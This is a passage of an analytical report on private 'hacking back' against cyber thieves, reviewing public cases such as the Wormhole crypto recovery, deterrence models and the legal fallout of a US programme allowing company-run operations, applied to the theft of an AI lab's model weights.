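Companies that struck back have sometimes learned useful things about their attackers, but no public case shows one permanently taking a stolen file away from a thief. The clearest success is the recovery of about $140 million in stolen cryptocurrency in 2023, which took a court order and help from the company whose software the thieves were using. Recovering a file is different because the thief can keep a copy. Most of the other accounts depend on unnamed sources, the word of criminals or a company's own publicity.

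### Looking inside the attacker's machine

In the best-known case, Google's engineers began to suspect in December 2009 that Chinese intruders were breaking into private Gmail accounts. The engineers gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they thought was the source, according to The New York Times' *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010). There they saw signs of attacks on at least 33 other companies, including Adobe and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. That detail comes from an unnamed government consultant, but Google's engineers spoke to the newspaper about the operation themselves.

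The report mentions no warrant and no permission from the server's owner. Google also doesn't seem to have gone through the local police. According to *Google attacks used addresses based in Taiwan* (2010), the head of Taiwan's internet crime unit said his department had not yet received the attacking addresses.

Google then alerted American officials and helped them assemble evidence that the organisers were in mainland China. The break-in also helped Google find other victims, and nobody prosecuted the company for it. However, the engineers conceded that even taking over the server had not given them conclusive proof of who was behind the attacks, and The New York Times reported that this uncertainty was holding back the White House's response.

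In late 2024 the security company Resecurity exploited a weakness in the site where the ransomware gang BlackLock published stolen data. It collected information about planned attacks, according to ITPro's *Security researchers hack BlackLock ransomware gang*. The gang had hidden its servers behind Tor, a network that hides a site's location, but Resecurity's *BlackLock Ransomware* (2025) explains that a configuration mistake exposed their real internet addresses. Resecurity was not retaliating for a theft of its own data, and it sells security services, so it had good reason to publicise a success.

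### Sending the attack back

In December 1999 a British group called the electrohippies tried to overload the World Trade Organization's website during its summit in Seattle. Conxion, the company hosting the site, traced the requests to the group's server and set its filtering software to send them back. The next day the group apologised on its own site to people who had had trouble reaching it, according to IT World Canada's *Fighting back against the hack*. Conxion was proud of its response and issued a press release about it.

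Conxion had no official authority to redirect the traffic, and the legality of doing so was unclear. The head of the New York police's computer crime unit compared it to returning unwanted mail to the sender, and thought it would be legal if Conxion worked only within its own system and added nothing to the traffic. But the redirected traffic could overload someone else's server, so this is a borderline case of hacking back.

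Conxion was also lucky that the trail led to the real attacker. A government security manager told IT World Canada about an administrator at another company who attacked the apparent source of an intrusion. The address was fake, and the administrator lost his job after the innocent target traced the counterattack to him and told his superiors.

The best-known suspected case of retaliation by banks is much less certain. In 2012 and 2013, attackers whom the United States linked to Iran flooded the websites of major American banks with traffic. The FBI later looked into whether hackers working for any of the banks had disabled servers used in the attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FBI probes whether banks hacked back as firms explore cyber offensive* (2014). Two unnamed people said JPMorgan Chase had advocated disabling the servers at a closed meeting in February 2013. A spokeswoman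 for the bank said no action was ever taken.

The Hill's *Major banks probed for revenge-hacking Iran* (2014) reported that the FBI would say little about the inquiry, although its spokeswoman cautioned companies against "taking offensive measures". No outcome has become public, so it is unknown whether a bank disabled the servers or whether disabling them shortened the attacks.

Blue Security, an Israeli company that fought junk email, used a method it considered legal. Its members installed a tool called Blue Frog to report spam. The company first asked the spammers, the businesses they advertised and those businesses' internet providers to remove its members from mailing lists. If that failed, it sent out a script that let each recipient's computer submit an opt-out request to the advertised website, using the site's order form if there was no other way. Hundreds of thousands of computers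 could do this at once (Singel, 2006, *Under Attack, Spam Fighter Folds*).

Critics said this amounted to a flood. Anne Mitchell, who ran an institute on spam policy, thought that filling in order forms this way broke computer crime laws. But Peter Swire, a law professor on Blue Security's advisory board, argued that American anti-spam law gave each person the right to send one opt-out request for each spam message.

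Blue Security's approach seemed to work for a while. The company said that six of the ten largest spam operations had agreed to use its software to remove its members' addresses from their lists. But this let spammers identify the members by checking which addresses the software had removed. A spammer known as PharmaMaster apparently did so and sent those people a torrent of threatening spam.

On 2 May 2006 PharmaMaster also began flooding Blue Security's servers from a large network of hijacked computers. When the company directed visitors to its blog, the spammer attacked the blog's host and took thousands of other blogs offline. The attacks also disrupted five hosting providers, according to The Register's *Blue Security calls it quits after attack by renegade spammer* (2006). Tucows, a large domain registrar, told Singel that the damage extended to hundreds of thousands of websites and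 mail servers it hosted.

Blue Security gave up two weeks later and closed the service. Its chief executive, Eran Reshef, said that continuing would cause a "full-scale cyber-war that we just don't have the authority to start". Krebs (2006) reported in *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down* that the company's site went down again within minutes of the announcement.

Blue Security's poor preparation may be partly to blame. In Computerwoche's *Blue Security waves white flag*, an executive at an internet monitoring firm said that others who fought spammers had built spare capacity into their networks, while Blue Security was "woefully under-prepared". Reshef claimed that PharmaMaster had help from an insider at a major internet provider, but some experts suspected Reshef was deflecting criticism, according to Vijayan (2006).

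### Keeping stolen files off the internet

In late 2014 hackers released films and internal documents stolen from Sony Pictures. BusinessTech's *Sony left spinning after massive hack* (2014) cites a report by the technology site Re/code, based on two unnamed people, that Sony was using hundreds of computers in Asia to flood the sites offering its documents. One source said the computers belonged to Amazon's cloud service. Amazon replied that the activity was "not currently happening" there, which doesn't rule out earlier activity.

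The Next Web (2014) described a gentler method, in which Sony offered fake copies of the files on file-sharing networks to waste downloaders' time. This involves no break-in, so it is legally quite different from flooding a website. Fake copies of the stolen films did appear, but nobody established who had made them, and Sony declined to comment. A security executive told The Philadelphia Inquirer that file-sharing sites soon used their rating systems to filter out the fakes. The stolen documents stayed available, and WikiLeaks published a searchable archive of them in April 2015.

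The closest match to the hypothetical theft of model weights happened at the chipmaker Nvidia in February 2022. A gang called Lapsus$ stole what it said was one terabyte of confidential data, then complained on Telegram that Nvidia had broken into the machine holding the data and encrypted it. The gang gave a plausible explanation: to use Nvidia's private network, it had to enrol its virtual machine in the company's device management system, which let Nvidia connect to it, according to CRN's *Nvidia Hacks Ransomware Gang Back To Block Data Leaks, Group Claims*.

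If Nvidia did hack back and encrypt the gang's machine, it achieved very little, because the gang had a backup. The gang later said that Nvidia had "tried but failed". ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists* reports that Nvidia confirmed the gang was leaking its data and said it had told the police, but did not respond to the claim that it had hacked back.

Quite possibly, nobody at Nvidia did anything. The Daily Swig reported that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had suggested on social media that the gang installed Nvidia's own software on its machine, triggered an automatic data-loss-prevention rule and mistook the result for an attack. This explanation fits the gang's description of the enrolment at least as well as a deliberate strike does. Either way, one copy became unreadable and the theft still succeeded.

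Six months later, the ransomware group LockBit began releasing files stolen from Entrust, a digital security company, and someone soon took down LockBit's leak site by flooding it with traffic. The traffic included a demand to delete Entrust's data, according to SecurityWeek. LockBit blamed Entrust, but Cisco Talos' *Multiple ransomware data leak sites experience DDoS attacks* (2022) describes the source as unknown. At least seven other gangs' leak sites had trouble in the same month, so the attacker may have been a rival gang or someone with a grudge against ransomware gangs in general.

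The flood of traffic delayed publication, and LockBit admitted that nobody had yet downloaded the files. But the pages the gang used to negotiate with victims and collect payments seem to have kept working. LockBit prepared to distribute 300 gigabytes of Entrust's data through file sharing instead, set up more mirror sites, and advertised for people to help it flood its victims with traffic.

### How the Wormhole money came back

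Wormhole is a bridge between blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. A user deposits ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and receives a "wrapped" token to use on another blockchain. The user can later exchange the token for the ether. In February 2022 hackers found a flaw that let them create 120,000 wrapped tokens without depositing anything. They exchanged these for other users' ether and stole more than $320 million, according to *High Court orders ethical crypto hack* (2024).

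Within a day, Tai Mo Shan, a subsidiary of the trading firm Jump, replaced the missing ether with its own and took over the legal rights to the stolen assets. Wormhole's operators sent the thieves a message through the ledger, offering $10 million if they returned the rest and explained the flaw, but received no reply.

For almost a year the victims could see much of the stolen ether but could not move it. Anyone can look up what a blockchain wallet holds, but moving the contents normally requires its private key, a secret number that only the thieves had. In January 2023, the thieves began depositing the money in "vaults" on an application called Oasis, where they used it as security for loans and bought more cryptocurrency.

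This was a mistake because the vaults depended partly on software that Oasis could change if four of its twelve keyholders agreed. On 16 February a group of friendly hackers showed Oasis that it could use this power to retrieve the assets, according to FXStreet's *Crypto assets tied to $320 million Wormhole hack retrieved by Oasis* (2023).

Tai Mo Shan went to the High Court in London because the company behind Oasis, Oazo Apps, was English. On 21 February the court ordered Oazo to take "all necessary steps" to seize the assets. Tai Mo Shan wasn't accusing Oazo of wrongdoing. The order was an emergency measure to support a lawsuit that Tai Mo Shan planned to bring against the thieves in New York, according to *US$400m proceeds of a highly publicised crypto hack successfully recovered* (2024) from Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers whose members acted for Tai Mo Shan.

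The ledger shows that Oasis added a new keyholder, which ran five transactions and then lost its access. The third transaction moved the thieves' vaults, along with their debts, under the new keyholder's control. A wallet linked to Jump supplied about $80 million to repay the loans, which released $218 million of assets. That left a net recovery of about $140 million, according to Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023). The court had ordered Oazo to send the assets to a wallet controlled by Tai Mo Shan's solicitors, although Blockworks guessed that Jump now held them.

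The solicitors had to keep them there while the New York court decided who owned them. Tai Mo Shan sued the unknown thieves within days, and in March 2024 it won by default because nobody answered. It then asked the High Court of England and Wales to enforce the judgment. In *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Persons Unknown* (2024), the judge let it notify the thieves by sending their wallets tokens with a link to the court papers. The judge also noted limited evidence of a connection to North Korea.

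The High Court of England and Wales held the final hearing in *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Oazo Apps Limited* (2024) on 16 July 2024, about 17 months after the seizure. Tai Mo Shan's barrister asked for the assets immediately. The judge hesitated and gave the thieves three more days to object, because they had received only three days' notice of the application.

Tai Mo Shan gained from the delay only by luck. The seized assets had roughly doubled in value, from $218 million to about $429 million by May 2024, so about half of Fountain Court's figure of more than $400 million comes from the later price rise. The price could also have fallen, and the solicitors could not have sold the assets without the court's permission.

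Oasis lost trust because many users had believed that nobody could move their assets without their key. One investor told DL News, in *Wormhole hack recovery 'sets a very dangerous precedent' for DeFi*, that even experienced developers had not known about the "backdoor", and worried that regulators would now press other applications to build one. Oasis called it a "previously unknown vulnerability" and said that the access existed only to protect users, according to CoinDesk (2023). Oasis also claimed the $10 million reward that Wormhole had advertised, and Tai Mo Shan settled the claim on confidential terms.

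Supporters of hacking back can fairly cite Wormhole as proof that a technical counterstrike can recover stolen property. But a court had ordered Oasis to act, and Oasis changed software it already had the power to change. This is closer to a hosting company suspending a customer's server than to the security engineer breaking into it.

### Why a stolen file can't come back the same way

A blockchain token is an entry in a ledger, and everyone who uses the ledger accepts the same version of it. When Oasis moved the thieves' assets, the entry changed for everyone, including the thieves. Copying the ledger beforehand would not have helped them, because the copies would only have shown what they used to hold.

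Each copy of a model's weights works by itself, without relying on a shared record, whether or not anyone else recognises the holder's right to it. A court could declare that the weights belong to the lab and order the hosting company to erase them, but a second copy in another country would still run.

The ledger also let Tai Mo Shan wait a year after the theft to act without losing anything essential. The thieves could move or exchange the ether, but they could not duplicate it, and anyone could see where it went. The lab cannot track its stolen weights this way, and the rented server may hold the only stolen copy for just a few hours.

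Even a stolen token can be recovered only if someone other than the thief can control it. If the Wormhole thieves had left the ether in their own wallet, Oasis could not have seized it, even if the English court had issued the same order.

### Individuals who strike back

Some people have hacked back without a company's backing. In January 2022 Alejandro Caceres, a security entrepreneur working from his home in Florida, repeatedly knocked every publicly visible North Korean website offline. He ultimately kept them down for more than a week, according to HITB's *A Vigilante Hacker Took Down North Korea's Internet* (2024). Phaup (2022) recounts that North Korean hackers had targeted him a year earlier, and that he said he had gone to the FBI and got no help.

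Caceres wanted to send a message. "If they don't see we have teeth, it's just going to keep coming," he told WIRED. He got publicity for his complaint, but there is no sign that North Korea hacked fewer people afterwards. Dave Aitel, another security researcher North Korea had targeted, agreed that the government had let the victims down but said he would not want to disrupt Western intelligence operations on the same machines, according to WIRED's *North Korea Hacked Him. So He Took Down Its Internet*.

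Others go after scam call centres. Scammers often persuade people to give them remote control of a computer, and a "scambaiter" who poses as a victim can sometimes use the same connection to get into the scammer's machine. A British YouTuber known as Jim Browning used such access to warn people while they were being scammed. He also got into the security cameras of a call centre near Delhi. The BBC broadcast the footage in March 2020, and Indian police raided the centre.

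Browning had no official authority, and entering the scammers' computers was probably an offence under British law. But he could listen to them at work, so he had much better evidence that he was in the right machine than a company usually has just after a theft. His best results came from observing the scammers and warning people. Some scambaiters delete the callers' files on camera, which may destroy records that police would need to find the victims.

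### How the cases compare

In the table, "none known" means that no court order, official approval or permission from the machine's owner has become public.

| Case | Aim | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conxion, 1999 | Stop a flood | None known; police thought it might be legal | The attackers' site apparently became hard to reach |
| Blue Security, 2006 | Make spammers remove its members | None; the company relied on anti-spam law | Some spammers complied, one fought back and the service closed |
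| Google, 2009 | Find the intruder | None known | Found other victims, but no proof of the sponsor |
| US banks, around 2013 (suspected) | Stop floods linked to Iran | None known | Unknown; JPMorgan denied taking any action |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 (reported) | Hinder downloads of stolen files | None known | The documents stayed available |
| Nvidia, 2022 (the thieves' claim) | Make the stolen copy unusable | None known | The thieves had a backup |
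| LockBit's leak site, 2022 (source unknown) | Stop publication of Entrust's files | None known | Delay, after which the gang strengthened its systems |
| Alejandro Caceres, 2022 | Punish and deter North Korea | None | Websites down for over a week; no known change in behaviour |
| Wormhole, 2023 | Recover cryptocurrency | English court order | About $140 million recovered, net of loans |
| Resecurity, 2024 | Learn a gang's plans | None known | Information about planned attacks, by its own account |
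| Scambaiters | Warn victims and expose scammers | Usually none | Some warnings and at least one police raid |

Hacking back worked better when people only gathered information. Google, Resecurity and Browning all learned things that others could use. Attempts to suppress stolen files were less successful because the thieves had a backup or could publish elsewhere. Both obstacles would be at least as great for model weights.

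Eleven entries are too few to give a success rate, and they aren't a fair sample because companies that hack back have reason to hide it. A company that announced it had broken into a server and deleted its data would be confessing to a crime, and one that had hit an innocent hospital would have even more reason to keep quiet. In 2014 Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some victims might be conducting offensive operations "without getting permission" from the government, but he gave no number.

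The public cases mostly came out because somebody wanted attention or a thief complained, so they could easily be unrepresentative. Suppose companies had hacked back 100 times and half of the attempts had worked. If 2% of the successes and 10% of the failures became public, people would hear of one success and five failures, and might conclude that hacking back rarely works. If successes were more likely to become public, because companies boasted about them, people would overestimate how often it works.

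Court records would normally help correct this, but Stener found that the federal government has never prosecuted anyone for hacking back. The lack of prosecutions might mean that hacking back is rare, that investigators can't prove who did it, or that prosecutors don't want to charge a victim. Wormhole is the best-documented case largely because Tai Mo Shan had to explain itself to judges in two countries.

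## Would retaliation deter thieves or provoke them?

A company's counterattack would probably deter few of the thieves who could steal a leading model's weights, because it would do little damage compared with what the weights are worth. Police operations have reduced some kinds of cybercrime, but sometimes for only a few weeks. Retaliation also gives the thief, or a government behind the thief, a reason to hit back, and an AI lab has far more to lose than a gang with a few rented servers.

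### The case for retaliation

Supporters of hacking back begin with the shortage of police. *Revisiting the Letter of Marque*, an essay on a personal blog that proposes licensing private hackers, repeats a claim that China has 50 times as many cybersecurity personnel as the United States. The figure seems to come from Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, who told Congress in 2023 that China's hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if those staff worked only on China. That comparison leaves out America's military, spy agencies and companies. Supporters could reply that many of the country's most skilled people work for companies, which is why they want companies to be allowed to hack back.

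The White House likewise argues that the private sector's "scale, speed, and capacity" give the United States an advantage in offensive operations, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026). Roberto Baldoni, the former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, argues in *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) that companies already own much of the relevant technology and that governments would waste money by duplicating it.

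Attacking costs very little. The average price of access to a hacked company fell from about $1,400 to $439 between 2023 and 2026, according to figures in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. A gang whose attack fails loses a few hundred dollars and some time, and can try again the next day. Good defences make each attempt less likely to succeed, but they don't add to what a gang loses when an attempt fails. Retaliation could, which is probably the best argument for it.

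Most of the serious proposals would keep companies under government control. *Deputising UK Counter-Cybercrime Operations*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that firms could carry out narrow, time-limited disruption under state supervision, and points to Singapore's system for deputising companies as a model. ISTS, a security institute at Dartmouth, brought together thirty experts in October 2025 and found that the US government wanted help from companies but lacked a coherent public framework for it. Baldoni would let companies act instantly on systems they control but require government authorisation to enter anyone else's.

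The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observes that most chief executives and boards don't see fighting Russian or Iranian security services as part of their business, and are neither prepared nor willing to take on the risk.

### What it takes to deter a thief

In the simplest account of deterrence, a thief holds back if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the victim identifies and hits the thief, *C* is what the hit costs the thief, and *G* is what the thief expects to gain. The thief's beliefs about these numbers matter more than the true values. A company that hacks back in secret, because doing so is illegal, may hurt one thief but does nothing to change what other thieves expect.

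Suppose a gang thinks it has a 10% chance of getting $20 million for the weights, as a ransom or from a buyer, so its expected gain is $2 million. If the lab wipes the gang's rented server, replacing it and losing some business might cost the gang $200,000. Even if that loss were certain, it would not outweigh the expected gain. A police operation that ruined the gang's whole business could cost it $10 million, and a 20% chance of that would cancel out the expected gain.

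A state might value the weights at $1 billion, which is modest given that training a leading model costs billions. The table uses a 30% chance of correctly identifying and hitting the thief in every case, and all the numbers are invented.

| Thief and response | Expected gain | Cost of the hit | Expected cost at 30% | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang, lab wipes its server | $2 million | $200,000 | $60,000 | No |
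| Gang, police ruin its business | $2 million | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |
| State, lab wipes its server | $1 billion | $1 million | $300,000 | No |
| State, other governments impose sanctions | $1 billion | $2 billion | $600 million | No |

Even if the lab were more likely to identify the thief, its threat to wipe a server would not deter the theft in either case, because the thief would lose too little. Even sanctions costing the state $2 billion would deter it only if they were at least 50% likely.

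Retaliation could also deter thieves by making theft less rewarding, because *G* falls if the thief expects the lab to delete the stolen copy. But if the chance of removing the last copy is 9%, as in the earlier illustration, weights worth $1 billion to a state would still be worth $910 million on average.

Retaliation makes more sense against thieves who earn little from each victim. A phishing crew that expects to make $500 from an attack might well stop if each attack carried a 5% chance of losing a $20,000 server, an expected loss of $1,000. The August programme mainly targets this sort of mass crime, so the case for it is stronger than the case for using it to protect model weights.

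### Why thieves can hide behind one another

The simple condition considers only the victim and the thief. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study the case where a victim has several suspects. Their model is a game between one defender and *n* possible attackers. First, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which could combine the malware, the servers and the language of the code, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

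The signal may miss an attack, suggest an attack that never happened, or point to the wrong attacker. An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender hits it. The defender gains *y* from hitting the guilty party and *y* − 1 from hitting an innocent one. Baliga and colleagues assume that *y* is less than 1, so the defender never wants to hit someone it knows to be innocent. They also assume that the defender would always rather avoid an attack than suffer one and retaliate successfully.

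The defender therefore hits a suspect only if the chance of guilt is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.4, for example, it must be more than 60% sure. The attacker attacks if *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of being hit. Any risk of being hit that it would face even without attacking gives it no reason to hold back. Careless retaliation against innocent groups therefore weakens deterrence, even if no one cares about the harm to those groups.

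When one group attacks more often, a lab has less reason to suspect the others. In the earlier example of a lab with ten equally likely suspects, a match with group A's methods made group A 67% likely to be guilty. If another group, B, starts attacking six times as often, group A's share of all attacks falls from one in ten to one in fifteen, and the same match makes it only 56% likely to be guilty. A lab that needs to be 60% sure would have retaliated against group A before but now won't. Group A can work this out and attack more often, which in turn makes the other groups less suspect.

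A defender that concentrates on its worst enemy may therefore encourage others to attack. Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 US defence strategy's focus on China and Russia for this reason. They find that a defender that can commit to a policy should be tougher on the attackers it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive. It may also do better to promise less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

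Better attribution can even weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks and recognises the rest. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes another third for Israeli ones and recognises the rest. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76% sure that it is, so it retaliates.

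Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, which look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 62%, and it stops retaliating against Israel too. In the end, Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks.

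In another example, where North Korea is the sole suspect, the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that investigators can sometimes find after an attack. Finding the code proves North Korea's guilt, but when investigators don't find it, the United States is less sure than it would have been before the discovery and retaliates less. With the numbers in the example, North Korea's chance of attacking rises from one in four to one in three.

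Investing in attribution can still be worthwhile. In the model, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can correctly identify who is behind the newly detected ones. The model also gives some support to retaliation, because a defender who is more willing to retaliate faces fewer attacks from everyone. However, the game ends after the defender's move, so it leaves out counterattacks and the harm that a strike on a hijacked server could do to a clinic or hosting company. A real company would have to consider both.

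Other models lead to more cautious conclusions. In *Strategic Aspects of Cyberattack, Attribution, and Blame* (2017), Edwards, Furnas, Forrest and Axelrod model a victim that chooses whether to blame the attacker publicly. Blame is useful only if the attacker is vulnerable to it. A victim that cannot punish the attacker effectively may do better to tolerate the attack, even when it knows who was responsible. They also show how an accident, or a third party seeking to cause trouble, could undermine a peace that both sides would have kept. The Hugging Face intrusion was roughly this kind of accident, and by not retaliating, the victim avoided making it worse.

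In *Optimal Hackback* (2010), Kesan and Majuca reject both a total ban on hacking back and unlimited permission. They argue for allowing it when the police and courts are ineffective, the victim is likely to hit the real attacker, and the damage it can prevent exceeds the likely harm to others. They would also make the company pay for any harm to innocent third parties, to give it a reason to be careful. On the night of the theft, the lab can't show that it is likely to hit the real attacker. Its chance of showing that the police and courts are ineffective depends on whether it has contacted the authorities yet.

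### How long disruption lasts

The best measurements come from police action against booters, websites that charge a few dollars a month to flood a target with junk traffic. The FBI took down 15 of them in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary fall in attacks. One booter quickly resumed at a new web address.

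The police tried again on a larger scale. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 it seized 13 more. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which warned anyone who registered that they were breaking the law. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared four sets of attack records with the levels expected from earlier trends and the time of year. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, so they had no obvious reason to play down the results.

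The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the effect lasted at most about six weeks. These figures may overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. More than half of the seized booters came back, typically within a day. The second wave had no clear effect on the number of attacks, and every booter it hit returned.

But the first wave did some lasting damage to the businesses it hit. Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned, and those that did attracted 80–90% fewer visits. Some operators said they were leaving the market because of the police. The total number of attacks recovered because new booters opened or customers found other methods. If each wave's effects lasted six weeks, suppressing the market permanently would take about nine successful waves a year, and the second wave gives little reason to think that each would work as well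 as the first.

A much cheaper campaign may have had a longer-lasting effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the advertisements, which cost a few thousand pounds, kept attacks on British targets flat for six months while attacks on other countries continued to grow. The effect disappeared shortly after the campaign ended.

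The results for ransomware are more encouraging. In February 2024, police from several countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the largest gangs, and gained access to its internal systems. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* from Chainalysis, which tracks ransom payments on public ledgers, found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of the year. Payments to all gangs fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. The Record reports that Chainalysis later found more payments and raised the 2024 figure to $892 million, which is still about 29% below the original figure for 2023.

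This compares one year with another, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the police. Another leading gang, ALPHV/BlackCat, cheated its partners and disappeared in early 2024. Victims were also getting better at restoring their files from backups. Some hackers who had worked with LockBit and ALPHV/BlackCat moved to a new gang, RansomHub, which listed more victims in 2024 than any other gang.

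The fall in payments did not bring a fall in attacks in 2025. Chainalysis counted about $820 million in payments that year and expected the total to rise to $900 million, roughly level with 2024. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks, while only 28% of victims paid. Gangs exaggerate these claims, however. One analyst told Chainalysis that up to 68% of the victims LockBit listed after the police operation were repeats or inventions. *Inside LockBit* (2025) recounts how LockBit survived and relaunched.

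LockBit allows a rare comparison between an unofficial attack and a police operation against the same gang. In August 2022, somebody without official authority flooded its leak site with traffic, which delayed the release of Entrust's files, and the gang responded by strengthening its systems. Eighteen months later, the police did far more damage. They had access to the gang's internal records, and governments later named and sanctioned its alleged leader and charged one of its alleged developers. Much of the underground stopped dealing with LockBit. A company that wipes a server can't easily expose the people who use it or scare off their partners.

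The police could hurt these groups because all of them depend on customers, partners or a reputation. An intelligence service that has stolen model weights for its own use has no customers to lose. These studies also measure later attacks and payments, but the lab's immediate problem is the stolen copy of its weights, which a gang would still have after being disrupted.

### When the other side hits back

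Mondaq warns companies in the US programme about "asymmetric retaliation" from criminals. A lab runs a service for paying customers, employs people whose names are easy to find and has secrets left to steal, while a criminal gang has rented machines it can replace. Suppose a strike on the gang's server costs the gang $200,000 but creates a 5% chance that the gang will knock the lab's service offline for a day, at a cost of $20 million. The lab's expected loss is $1 million, five times the gang's loss. Blue Security was in this position in 2006, when one angry spammer put it out of business.

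The gang could also publish the weights, letting anyone download them for free. A thief who hopes to sell the weights has a reason to keep them scarce, but a counterattack that fails to delete every copy might remove that reason.

The danger is different if the server belongs to a state. In 1998, the US Defense Department found intruders in its computers while the country was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators first blamed Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The government had time to discover its mistake before retaliating, but a company that responds within minutes would not.

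A foreign government that finds an American company in its systems must also decide whether the US government sent it. Before August 2026, it could take into account that US law banned private hacking and that no public programme allowed it. Now some companies may have written permission, and outsiders don't know which. An unauthorised strike by a lab could easily look like an official one. Criminals might also use this confusion to pose as American contractors, since the model by Baliga and colleagues predicts that attackers prefer to imitate groups already known to be aggressive.

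Critics in the United States share some of these worries. Volz reports in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals* that former officials fear the programme could lead to chaos. One former senior intelligence official thought companies might be able to do things that the government's own security agencies may not.

Staff could also face charges abroad. Engadget's *US government to allow private companies to carry out cyberattacks* points out that the memorandum doesn't address this risk. Other governments, such as China's or Russia's, could charge American contractors in much the same terms that the US used against i-Soon's employees in 2025. AI researchers travel often and have colleagues and family abroad, so an arrest warrant could affect a lab's staff more than it would a hacker who never leaves Russia.

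### When a company's act becomes its government's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in international law for when a state is responsible for what private people do. The rules are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely treat most of them as binding law. A state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for actions it later adopts as its own.

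If the security engineer breaks into the rented server on her own initiative, the United States is probably not responsible, though it could become responsible if officials endorsed the break-in afterwards. But officials must approve and direct in writing each operation that a contractor carries out under the August programme. It is hard to see how the United States could deny responsibility for an operation that followed those directions.

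The state's responsibility is less certain if the contractor exceeds its instructions. If the law empowers the contractor to exercise governmental authority, the state remains responsible even when the contractor goes beyond its powers. If the contractor is a private company following the state's instructions, the state may not be responsible for acts that ignore them, unless it still had effective control. The country that was hacked may ignore this distinction while its servers are down.

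Responsibility matters because it affects how the other country may respond. The injured state can take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that are allowed in response to another state's unlawful act. They must be proportionate, must not involve force and must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations. Only states can take them, so a lab can't claim this right.

Under the same rules, a countermeasure must target a state that has broken the law, but the US programme's memorandum excludes hackers whom a foreign state wholly directs. The programme therefore covers cases where the argument for a countermeasure is usually weakest. The United States could argue that the host country broke its own duty by knowingly sheltering the hackers. It could also ask that country for consent, or claim that a limited intrusion breaks no rule of international law.

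America's allies disagree about that last claim. Britain has held since 2018 that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, although other rules still apply. France announced in 2019 that another state's unauthorised entry into French systems could violate France's sovereignty. If the rented server were in Paris, a US contractor who deleted the file could cause a dispute with France even if every other customer's data survived.

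France has also campaigned against private hacking back. In 2018 it launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding declaration that asks its supporters to stop companies from hacking back "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". The United States joined in 2021. The engineer's plan clearly fits that description. The August programme may not, because a contractor is supposed to act for the government's purposes. That argument is harder to make if the contractor is also the victim's paid supplier and the operation is meant to destroy the victim's stolen file.

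The declaration's wording is unlikely to satisfy French critics. Roussey (2026), in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, argues that private hack-backs are unacceptable to France and that the international community should not allow them. Baldoni, writing for an American think tank on European policy, calls the memorandum an important step but wants the United States and its European allies to agree on compatible procedures. An essay from RUSI argues that Britain should also accredit private offensive cyber work.

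The reaction in China's state media was hostile. In Global Times' *US cyberattack push risks fueling ‘privateer-style’ cyber piracy, disrupts global cyberspace order*, Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy accused Washington of planning to issue "cyber privateering licenses" and predicted that American companies would pose as independent hackers while attacking other countries. His comments were not an official Chinese statement, but they show how easily a Chinese investigator might mistake an American company's actions for the US government's.

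Two weeks later, China's foreign ministry condemned a much milder American action. US authorities had seized web addresses under a court order, alleging that Chinese state hackers used them. A ministry spokesman called the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). China protests even court-approved seizures, so its protests are a poor guide to which actions would make it retaliate.

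Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* cites China's revision of its defence mobilisation law, 16 days after the memorandum, as a more practical response. The law covers the use of civilians and civilian resources for national defence. But a government rarely drafts and passes such a revision in 16 days, so China had probably begun the work for other reasons.

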